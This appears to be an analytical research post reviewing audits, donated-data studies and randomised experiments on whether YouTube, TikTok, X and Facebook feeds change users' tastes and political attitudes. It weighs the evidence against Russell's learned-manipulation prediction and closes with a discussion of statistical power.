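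They conclude that political viewing on YouTube mostly reflects people's own preferences, but acknowledge that they can't rule out the recommender as a cause, because the logs contain the videos people chose but not the ones YouTube offered them. Later writers can be less careful. For example, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes such account-level data as having overturned the claim that YouTube's algorithm drives radicalisation.

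### Recommendations that people saw and followed

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days each. The extension saved both the videos they watched and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used experts' lists of "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones, and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

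They defined falling down a "rabbit hole" by four conditions, which they applied one after another:

| Condition added | Participants | Video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The participant did not subscribe to it | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

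So rabbit holes were rare, although 3% of YouTube's users would be a great many people. But the two subscription conditions exclude most of the visits in which a recommendation led to a more extreme channel. Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of what the user wants. That makes sense for measuring unsolicited exposure, but a user who subscribed in 2018 may have subscribed because YouTube recommended the channel. They would then be attributing to her a taste that the recommender helped to create. They acknowledge in their limitations that recommendations may have increased some people's resentment before anyone measured it.

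Many participants had their resentment measured twice, in late 2018 and in 2020. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, so people mostly kept their positions relative to one another. But the correlations would be just as high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. A large change among the heaviest viewers of extremist channels would also hardly affect the correlations, because 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels.

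In a later study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year in between. The surveys measured how willing people were to support illegal or violent action over issues such as abortion and immigration. The researchers compared 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with 286 who hadn't.

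The videos the first group watched contained 13% more language expressing grievance and 6.8% more expressing anger. Over the year, however, that group's exposure to both declined, while the other group's exposure to anger rose by 11%. Increasingly angry videos therefore can't explain why the 52 changed, though what they watched early in the year might have had a lasting effect. Some of them may not have changed at all. Each person answered questions on two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had shifted further toward extremism. People's answers vary a little from one survey to the next, so the shift chosen this way will on average be toward extremism even if nobody's views have changed.

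### Donated TikTok histories

TikTok users can download a list of the videos they have watched and donate it to researchers. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected 100 of these lists for *Counting How the Seconds Count* and analysed up to 160 days of each, or about 36,000 videos per person. They used an AI model that processes picture and sound to sort the videos into 100 clusters, such as pets, make-up tutorials and people talking to the camera while they cook.

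These people's viewing did not become more concentrated, which it should have if TikTok had been narrowing their tastes. On a typical day, a user spent about half of their viewing time on five clusters, and that share stayed level throughout. But about four of the top five clusters on any day had not been in the top five the day before, and over the whole period a user's top five accounted for only about 22% of their viewing time.

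Masood and colleagues take this to mean that people's interests rotate. Some of the rotation must be chance, since someone who likes twenty subjects equally will have a different top five each day without any change in taste. But concentration can stay level while preferences change. A person could replace all their interests over five months and still spend half of each day's viewing on five subjects.

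The videos in people's feeds also became less popular over time, as measured by likes, whereas those shown to the sock puppets whose feeds filled up with cooking became more popular. Masood and colleagues suggest that TikTok moved on to niche videos as it collected more data on each user. But if the researchers looked up the number of likes after receiving the histories, some of the decline may be due to the most recently watched videos having had less time to collect them.

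Time spent on TikTok rose over the same period, and *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) found a similar rise in an earlier set of histories. When the Washington Post analysed histories from 800 Americans, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 in five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours (Gallagher, *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, 2025). *Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) reports that the newspaper ranked people by how active they were at the start. Some may have been ranked as light users only because they had a quiet first week, and they would tend to watch more later, which would exaggerate the rise. By the same reasoning, heavy users should have watched less later, but they didn't, so some of the rise among light users is probably real. The rise shows a growing habit, but it doesn't show that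 people would choose differently from the same set of videos.

*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner et al., 2026) compared the TikTok histories of 624 people before Germany's 2025 election with their stated political preferences. Most of the political videos in the histories matched those preferences. This match can't show whether TikTok adapted to its users' politics or helped to form them.

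### How counterfactual bots work

None of these logs contains the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have watched under a different recommender or none. The bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues approximates one. They took the YouTube histories of 125 real people from a panel that ran from October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two of these people watched mostly centrist news, and the other 93 watched varying amounts of far-right content. For each person, the experiment went as follows:

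1. Four bots with separate accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, in the same order.
2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped copying and followed YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the third chose at random from the homepage.

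Up to the switch, YouTube had the same information about all four bots. Apart from some randomness in what YouTube shows, any later difference between them comes from whether they followed the person's choices or the recommendations. The researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most people to average out the randomness.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that kept copying. For centrists the gap was small, but it grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. On the researchers' scale, the average video scores 0 and a far-right one scores above 0.16. Each additional far-right video in the copied history widened the predicted gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 more would widen it by about 0.05. The recommendations didn't become more or less partisan over the 60 videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results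 for far-left viewers and for bots that subscribed to the person's favourite channels. They also found that the recommender had no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos watched.

In a separate test, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, regardless of how many videos the bots had watched before it. The homepage took longer to change, especially after the longer history, and still contained a few far-right videos at the end.

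### Does the gap measure the user's own taste?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between a user and the matching bots the user's "preference", and conclude that preferences are the main determinant of what people watch. They also describe these preferences as "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the system. The experiment can't establish where the preferences come from, because it takes the user's taste at the moment of the switch as given.

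Imagine a man who would watch videos with an average score of 0.02 if he had never used a recommender. Over two years, YouTube's recommendations move him to 0.20, and YouTube now offers him videos that average 0.15. The experiment would compare two futures:

following recommendations − continuing as he is = 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05

It would correctly find that the recommender is now more moderate than he is. But his preference shift depends on a comparison of two pasts:

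his viewing now − his viewing without the recommender = 0.20 − 0.02 = +0.18

The method credits the whole gap of 0.05 to the man, although in this example he would never have had the taste without YouTube.

The finding about bursts has the same problem. In their earlier study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had found that people who watched several far-right videos in one session watched more of them afterwards. In the bot experiment, real users went on to watch more partisan videos after such a burst than the bots that followed recommendations, so YouTube wasn't simply showing them more. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, by Brown, quotes one of the researchers, Amir Ghasemian, who attributes the later viewing to "a change in user preferences toward more partisan videos". Even if he is right, the experiment doesn't show whether a change in taste led these people to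 watch the burst or the burst changed their tastes. If the burst changed their tastes, it would matter a good deal whether YouTube had recommended those videos.

The copying bot also doesn't represent a person without a recommender, because the real user chose from pages that YouTube had filled. Suppose every sidebar contains nine mild videos and one extreme one, and the user always picks the extreme one. A bot that picks at random will mostly watch mild videos, so the recommender will appear to have a moderating effect, even though it supplied every extreme video the user watched.

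In a summary by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, Hosseinmardi says users might have watched the same content, or worse, without recommendations. The far-right reading habits in the earlier panel partly support this, though someone who developed a preference for far-right politics on YouTube would probably start reading about it elsewhere too.

If YouTube's recommendations gradually lead people from the centre to the far right, they must at some point be more partisan than what those people would choose for themselves. The experiment covered centrists as well as light, medium and heavy viewers of far-right content. In every group, the recommendations were on average no more partisan than what users chose for themselves, so it's hard to see how they could lead large numbers of people to the far right.

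This reply is strong but leaves some gaps. It doesn't cover YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce borderline content, and some of the heavy viewers may have acquired their tastes before then. The sample could also miss a small group of susceptible people. If one centrist in 50 were susceptible, a random sample of 32 would have about an even chance of including none. A recommender can also make its users more extreme without being more extreme than they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that hardened partisans by showing them posts from the opposing side. In a bot experiment, that phase would lower the average partisan score and look like moderation. But the simulated recommender later returned to posts from the user's own side, and YouTube's recommendations had no such trend on average.

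The result rules out the popular picture of the rabbit hole, at least as a typical experience on desktop YouTube in early 2023. On average, a viewer with a partisan history who simply accepted the recommendations would not have ended up with more partisan videos than they were already choosing. The separate test also makes it unlikely that YouTube's sidebar kept people on far-right content after they had turned to something else. Slower changes remain possible, as do changes in non-political tastes. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that the same experiment over many months might turn out differently.

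### People who leave

A recommender can also change its audience by driving some kinds of users away, as when a news site's inflammatory articles put off moderate readers. A study that follows only the users who stay will miss this, because their own preferences may not have changed.

Donated histories are especially prone to this problem. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) accepted only TikTok histories with at least 90 days of activity, and TikTok provides only the last 180 days. Masood and colleagues recruited regular users and required at least 1,000 videos. These rules ensure enough data to analyse, but they exclude anyone who tried TikTok for a month and left. They may also explain part of the rise in viewing time, because people losing interest are less likely to have a long recent history to donate.

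Users quitting could bias estimates of preference shift in either direction. If people quit when they notice their tastes changing in ways they dislike, those who remain will have changed less than those who left, and the study will understate the shift. If the users who quit are those the recommender failed to influence, the study will overstate the shift.

Chandio and Nithyanand excluded anyone with fewer than 50 recorded videos, which removed about two thirds of their participants. The remaining third included 52 of the 158 people who had become more extreme and 286 of the 855 who hadn't, or 33% of each group, so the filter didn't favour either group. This is only a partial check, because the filter applied only to people who had completed both surveys, and some people fell below 50 videos because they had turned off the tracking or watched on another device.

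In the four-year YouTube panel, the number of people watching far-right videos fell slightly between 2016 and 2019, while the far-right share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Either the remaining viewers grew keener, or casual viewers left and more dedicated ones took their place. Only the first would be a preference shift. Because the panel covered browsing across the whole web, researchers could have distinguished the two by tracking each viewer from their first far-right video onward, including those who later stopped watching. The published month-to-month comparisons include people only while they keep watching political channels.

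## Read experiments that measure people's attitudes and choices

A randomised experiment can show how groups of people would have turned out with a different feed. Tracking alone can't show this, even if a study follows every viewer for years. Researchers assign each person a feed at random, so the groups start out alike except for luck. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the feeds caused the difference. Researchers can also ask people what they think, which is impossible with sock puppets.

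Experiments therefore test Russell's prediction more directly than audits do, but they vary widely in what they compare and in how long they last, from half an hour to half a year. Most ask about politics, and only a few record what people choose to watch. It also matters whether the participants are new to the algorithm or have used it for years.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation YouTube

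In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looks like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In three of them, participants answered questions about the issue and came back about a week later to watch. Each person began with a video arguing for one side, then picked each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total, and had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants then answered the questions again.

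Participants were randomly assigned to one of two recommenders. The slanted one offered three videos from the same side as the one just watched and one from the other side, while the balanced one offered two from each. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side.

The slanted recommendations had little effect on attitudes, which Liu and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The only significant effects came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments with this design, where the slanted recommender moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had begun with a conservative video 0.05. The slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on trust in the media or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their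 own party and toward the other.

These null results are somewhat informative because the experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The questions could also detect changes in opinion, since among moderates shown slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one.

People's viewing changed more than their opinions. The share of liberal videos people chose was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones for conservatives, and 6 points higher for liberals. But the two recommenders gave people different videos to choose from. Someone picking at random from the slanted recommendations would have a 75% chance of getting a next video that matched the side they started on, then 62.5%, about 56% and about 53% for the three after that. The average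 is 62%, compared with 50% for the balanced recommendations, so random picking alone would produce a 12-point gap. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that anyone had come to want more videos from their own side.

Another result is closer to a measure of taste. On the balanced site, every menu had two liberal and two conservative videos, regardless of what the person had watched before. Moderates who had begun with a conservative video chose liberal videos about as often as moderates who had begun with a liberal one. A test for preference shift needs to compare choices from the same menu. This comparison is close to that, and it found no shift. However, the two groups differed only in which side their first video took, and one video may be too little to change anyone's preferences.

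In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. For some the videos became steadily more extreme, and for others they stayed about equally extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on attitudes, although moderates shifted modestly toward whichever side they had watched.

The slanted recommendations also affected how long some people watched. In one minimum-wage experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In the gun-control experiment, moderates who began with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suspect that their "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal and disliked being offered mostly conservative videos. A recommender rewarded for viewing time would soon learn to slant recommendations for people like the first group but not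 for people like the second. It could do so without changing anyone's mind, as in reallyeli's mundane explanation.

An exposure of 23 minutes is long for persuasion research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with the months or years that people spend on YouTube, and the recommendations didn't adapt to the individual. The experiments count against the idea that a handful of videos can greatly change political attitudes. Liu and colleagues say that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

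### A month of hidden news

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment on YouTube itself, in which 2,142 frequent users installed a browser extension for a month. After a week of recording, the extension spent two weeks playing videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in a hidden browser tab for some of the users. YouTube treated the videos as part of their viewing history and began to recommend more news.

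They then watched more news, and the increase continued after the hidden videos stopped. Another group saw a banner on YouTube about the benefits of following the news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. Yu and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or their support for democratic norms, among other outcomes. People did not spend less time on YouTube either.

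YouTube was still recommending more news after the extension stopped, so the lasting increase in news viewing may not reflect a new taste for news. The experiment shows that a recommender can change what people watch for weeks by changing what is easy to find. It doesn't show whether people would have chosen more news if their recommendations had returned to what they were before.

### Seven weeks on X

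In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed.

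Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing the 580 chronological-feed users who switched with the 626 who didn't. They measured the effect of switching it off by comparing the 1,841 algorithmic-feed users who switched with the 1,918 who didn't.

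The table gives effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from one another. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative attitudes. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals where Gauthier and colleagues state them in the text.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
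| All policy and news attitudes | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

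Among those who switched the algorithm on, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 41% had negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among those who stayed on the chronological feed, the figures were 20% and 33%.

Switching the algorithm on and switching it off probably did have different-sized effects on attitudes, although a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish this by themselves. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, attitudes would have moved by −0.12. The published p-value for switching off implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal. The asymmetry is much less certain for engagement, which fell when people switched the algorithm off, with an interval that only just includes zero.

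The algorithm didn't make people more Republican or more hostile to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues note that partisanship and affective polarisation are hard to change over short periods, while opinions about current events are less rigid. The shift in opinions seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The feed may have moved people on particular questions toward a side they were already open to, without changing which side they identified with.

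### How an effect can outlast the feed

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues examined what people saw and whom they followed. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. Conservative posts made up about 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 22% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% and 27%.

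People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, an increase of 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32). Once a user follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. This explains how the algorithm's influence could continue after someone switches it off:

algorithm shows an activist's posts → user follows the activist → posts keep coming in either feed

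The extension provided a way to check this. After the seven weeks, it recorded what participants would have seen in the chronological feed, even if they had been using the algorithmic one. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts there than those who hadn't. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts as before. The extension data come from only the 599 people who ran it at the end, a small part of the sample.

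Following an account is a choice of content, so it is closer to a preference than an opinion about Ukraine is. But people with the algorithm on came across more activists, which gave them more chances to follow them. Freitas-Groff's distinction between preferences and information matters here because some of the new followers may always have liked such posts but not known of the accounts. This can explain the new follows without any change in taste, but it can't explain the change in political opinions.

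Participants weren't randomly assigned to the feeds they used before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users of the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more often for hard news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. However, they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. If people who seek out a chronological feed also respond more strongly to algorithmic content, switching the algorithm on and switching it off could have different effects even if its influence didn't persist. Switching it on and then off again for the same people would have removed this doubt.

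### What the Meta experiment could not reveal

The best-known evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political attitudes comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Some people had suggested returning to chronological feeds because they feared that algorithms polarise users, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested such a change with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms. For three months, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random selection of consenting users. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

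These users spent much less time on the platforms. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from a New York University research centre, reports that content from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by 68.8%, from a base of 2.6% of the feed, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. The researchers detected no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

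This experiment switched off the algorithm for people who already used it, so it could miss lasting changes that had happened earlier. For example, a feed might move two similar users from 40 to 50 on a scale of political attitudes during their first year. If the change lasts, both will still be at 50 three months after one of them loses the algorithm. The experiment would then find no difference between them, although both would be at 40 if they had never used the feed.

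More generally, suppose the feed originally moved people by an amount *a*, and a fraction *r* of that change fades during the experiment. Then

measured effect of switching off = −r × a

A result near zero can mean that either *a* or *r* is small. On X, Gauthier and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.12. Their interval for the effect of switching the algorithm off goes down to about −0.03. If long-standing users of the algorithm had once moved as far as the new ones did, at most about a quarter of that change faded in seven weeks.

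The Meta result therefore shows that three months on a chronological feed made no detectable difference to existing users' politics. It is weak evidence on whether the algorithm had influenced them in earlier years. It doesn't suggest that the algorithm did influence them, either, since the result would be the same if the algorithm had never affected anyone.

The comparison with X casts doubt on at most part of the Meta finding. Switching X's algorithm on didn't change affective polarisation, so we don't need a lasting effect to explain why switching Meta's algorithm off didn't change it either. A lasting effect is a more useful explanation for opinions on policy and current events, which did change on X, though the difference may instead be between the platforms.

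Joshua Tucker, one of the Meta researchers, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the answer might have been different after two years instead of three months, or outside an election, when people hear less about politics from television and radio.

Some effects do reverse when people give up more than the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This fits their explanation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, whereas a chronological feed still shows them those accounts.

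### Changing what the algorithm ranks highly

Researchers can also keep people on an algorithmic feed and reorder its posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension to move posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. After ten days with fewer such posts near the top, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

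*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings in parallel on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used either an altered feed or the ordinary one for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from credible and politically varied sources. When pooled, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. People felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own.

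The contrast with Gauthier and colleagues' null result on affective polarisation may reflect what each experiment tested. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X already offered, each with plenty of partisan content, while the Piccardi and Stray studies changed the feed to reduce hostility. Their effects were still small, although Stray and colleagues could only alter feeds on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

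Stray and colleagues' engagement data bear on whether polarised users are worth more to a platform. If they are, making people less polarised should reduce the time they spend there. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users were also seeing different posts, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of each change came from the posts and how much from any change in the users. The increase on X suggests that its ordinary ranking wasn't maximising the time users spent there. If it missed that gain, it may well also miss subtler gains from changing users' tastes, though X doesn't necessarily rank posts to maximise time alone.

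### What the recommender kept from the bedtime campaign

On X, an effect could last because people didn't unfollow the accounts they had followed. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied on the Chinese video platform, the campaign's effect seems to have lasted because the recommender retained what it had learned from people's behaviour.

The intervention boosted at most one video per user, and only about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet the treatment group's total use of the app stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

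The platform had stopped boosting the reminders by then, so the boost itself can't explain the difference. Luo and colleagues found that in the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose by about 4% and anime by 2.5%, while the shares for current affairs and books fell. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. This is what one would expect if the recommender had inferred broader interests from people's responses to the reminders.

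Luo and colleagues also checked whether users had simply become more attached to the app. They found no change in the time people spent on live streams, which a separate system recommends. Use also didn't change among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and so couldn't have received the boost.

Some details fit the researchers' account less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games did. If the recommender had detected a neglected interest in celebrities, we would expect celebrity videos to gain the most. The researchers also predicted that feeds would change most for people who had been getting a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant. The evidence that the recommender learned from the campaign is fairly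 strong, but it's less clear what it learned.

In almost every category, users in the treatment group watched a larger proportion of the videos recommended to them, both during the campaign and afterwards. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better recommendations within each category, but it could also have happened because users' tastes had become easier to satisfy. We can't distinguish between these explanations without comparing users' choices from the same set of videos.

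Even if tastes did change, this wouldn't be user tampering. Employees designed the campaign to get people to use the app less at night. Use rose during the campaign itself, so the recommender didn't give up engagement at first to gain more later. Still, these results could lead a company to run more such campaigns, and Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use them deliberately to uncover hidden preferences. A company that kept the campaigns with the best long-term engagement would add an outer loop, which could favour campaigns that change tastes as well as campaigns that reveal them.

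### Influence and learned manipulation

These experiments can show that a feed influenced people. For that influence to count as learned manipulation, training must also have favoured the feed because of how people engaged after it changed them.

X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because their posts attracted more immediate responses. Its published scoring code, which dates from 2026, rewards such responses. Alternatively, the company may have preferred this content for reasons unrelated to engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but also that earlier research found the algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. Or the system may have learned to promote these posts because people engage more once their opinions have moved to the right. In all three cases, participants would have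 received the same posts and changed their minds in the same way. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary how the recommender is trained as well as which feed people get.

The rise in engagement on X doesn't show whether changing users' opinions increases engagement, because the posts alone could have caused the whole rise. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, and popular posts may hold people's attention from the first day. As an invented example, suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day on the chronological feed and would spend 34 on the algorithmic feed with their opinions unchanged. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, their opinions have shifted and they spend 35. The experiment would record a gain of 5 minutes, but only one of those minutes would come from the shift in opinions. If the user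 had spent 34 minutes instead, the same shift would have added no engagement.

Most of these experiments also measured attitudes rather than tastes in content. Political attitudes are relevant to Russell's version of the argument, but a person can change their mind about Zelensky and keep clicking on the same football clips. They can also develop a taste for angry political videos without changing their answers to a policy survey.

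For the same reason, we can't call the shift on X a shift toward easily satisfied preferences. Conservative opinions might make a user more engaged, less engaged or neither. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and engagement in the same experiment, but they didn't test whether users whose opinions had moved then engaged more with the same posts than users whose opinions hadn't.

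## Decide how much a weak result should count

Liu and colleagues found almost no change in political opinions after 23 minutes of slanted recommendations, while Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks on X's algorithm. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an effect that takes weeks to build could be too small to detect after 23 minutes. A weak result is evidence against Russell's prediction only if the study could have detected the effect he predicts.

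### How many people a study needs

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offers medical statisticians a rule that is easy to remember. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 16/d²

people in each group. The 16 comes from the size of chance differences. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). An estimate counts as significant if it is about 2 standard errors from zero, and for 80% of estimates to get that far, the true difference has to be about 2.84 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.84√(2/n) gives n ≈ 16/d². Since d is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

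By this rule, detecting a shift of 0.12 takes about 1,100 people per group. Gauthier and colleagues detected it with about 600 per group, partly because they adjusted for what they already knew about each participant. Lehr's full formula is 16s²/d², where d is the shift and s measures how much people differ, and adjustment reduces s. The confidence interval on X suggests that the adjustment removed nearly half of the variance, which lowers the number needed to about 600.

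Now suppose that the effect on X built up evenly and that participants spent 30 minutes a day on their feeds. Both figures are assumptions. Seven weeks would then amount to 1,470 minutes, and a session of 23 minutes would produce a shift of

0.12 × 23/1,470 ≈ 0.002

standard deviations. Detecting that would take 16/0.002², or some four million people per group. Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 for all four of their experiments and had trouble finding more. They acknowledge that if the effects are smaller than their experiments could detect, it may be difficult ever to identify them under controlled conditions.

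A platform can run experiments on the necessary scale. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, some subscribers kept an old version of the recommender while others got every improvement as Netflix released it. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment could have detected a difference in viewing of about 0.002 standard deviations. Netflix records viewing automatically, but it would have to survey subscribers to measure their opinions.

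Researchers without access to a platform would do better to run longer studies. If the effect builds up evenly, extending a study from 23 minutes to seven weeks makes the effect 64 times as large and reduces the number of people needed by a factor of 64², or about 4,000.

### If early exposure matters more

The four million figure depends heavily on the assumption that the 0.12 builds up evenly. The table shows how the figure changes if more of the 0.12 builds up early.

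| How the effect builds up | Shift after 23 minutes | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 0.002 | 4 million |
| With the square root of viewing time | 0.015 | 71,000 |
| Half of it in the first session | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| All of it in the first session | 0.12 | 1,100 |

Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. Assuming a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is a guess, those effects are 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. Their more sensitive experiments could then have detected the shift in the last row but probably not the one above it. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested different feeds and asked different questions, but it suggests that the null result from Liu and colleagues is strong evidence only against effects that appear almost immediately.

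Some effects on opinion appear quickly. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which political videos averaging 52 seconds changed people's attitudes to policy.

The data from X also suggest that the effect builds up unevenly over longer periods. After seven weeks, 41% of the people who had newly switched the algorithm on had negative views of Zelensky, the same as among those who had used it all along. The Trump investigations were unacceptable to 25% of the first group and 23% of the second. If the effect kept growing at the same rate for years, the long-standing users should have been much more conservative. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand, and nobody had years of exposure to posts about such recent events.

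Other responses take much longer. For 21 months, the music service Pandora played different numbers of adverts to almost 35 million listeners, with the heaviest group hearing more than twice as many as the lightest. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that listeners were three times as sensitive to the adverts in the long run as in the short run. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes an 18-month Pandora experiment in which the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Irritation with adverts isn't a change in musical taste, so these periods may not apply to recommendations. But a feed might well change opinions and viewing tastes at different speeds, just as the adverts affected listening and subscriptions at different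 speeds.

### Errors that a larger sample won't fix

A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it can't fix an experiment that makes the wrong comparison. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes this problem in research on teenagers' mental health. Critics of social media worry about what happens when teenagers join it and stay for years, and nearly everyone they know does the same. Most experiments ask existing users to quit for a few weeks while their friends keep using it. Felton argues that small effects in such experiments are therefore only weak evidence against large effects in the world.

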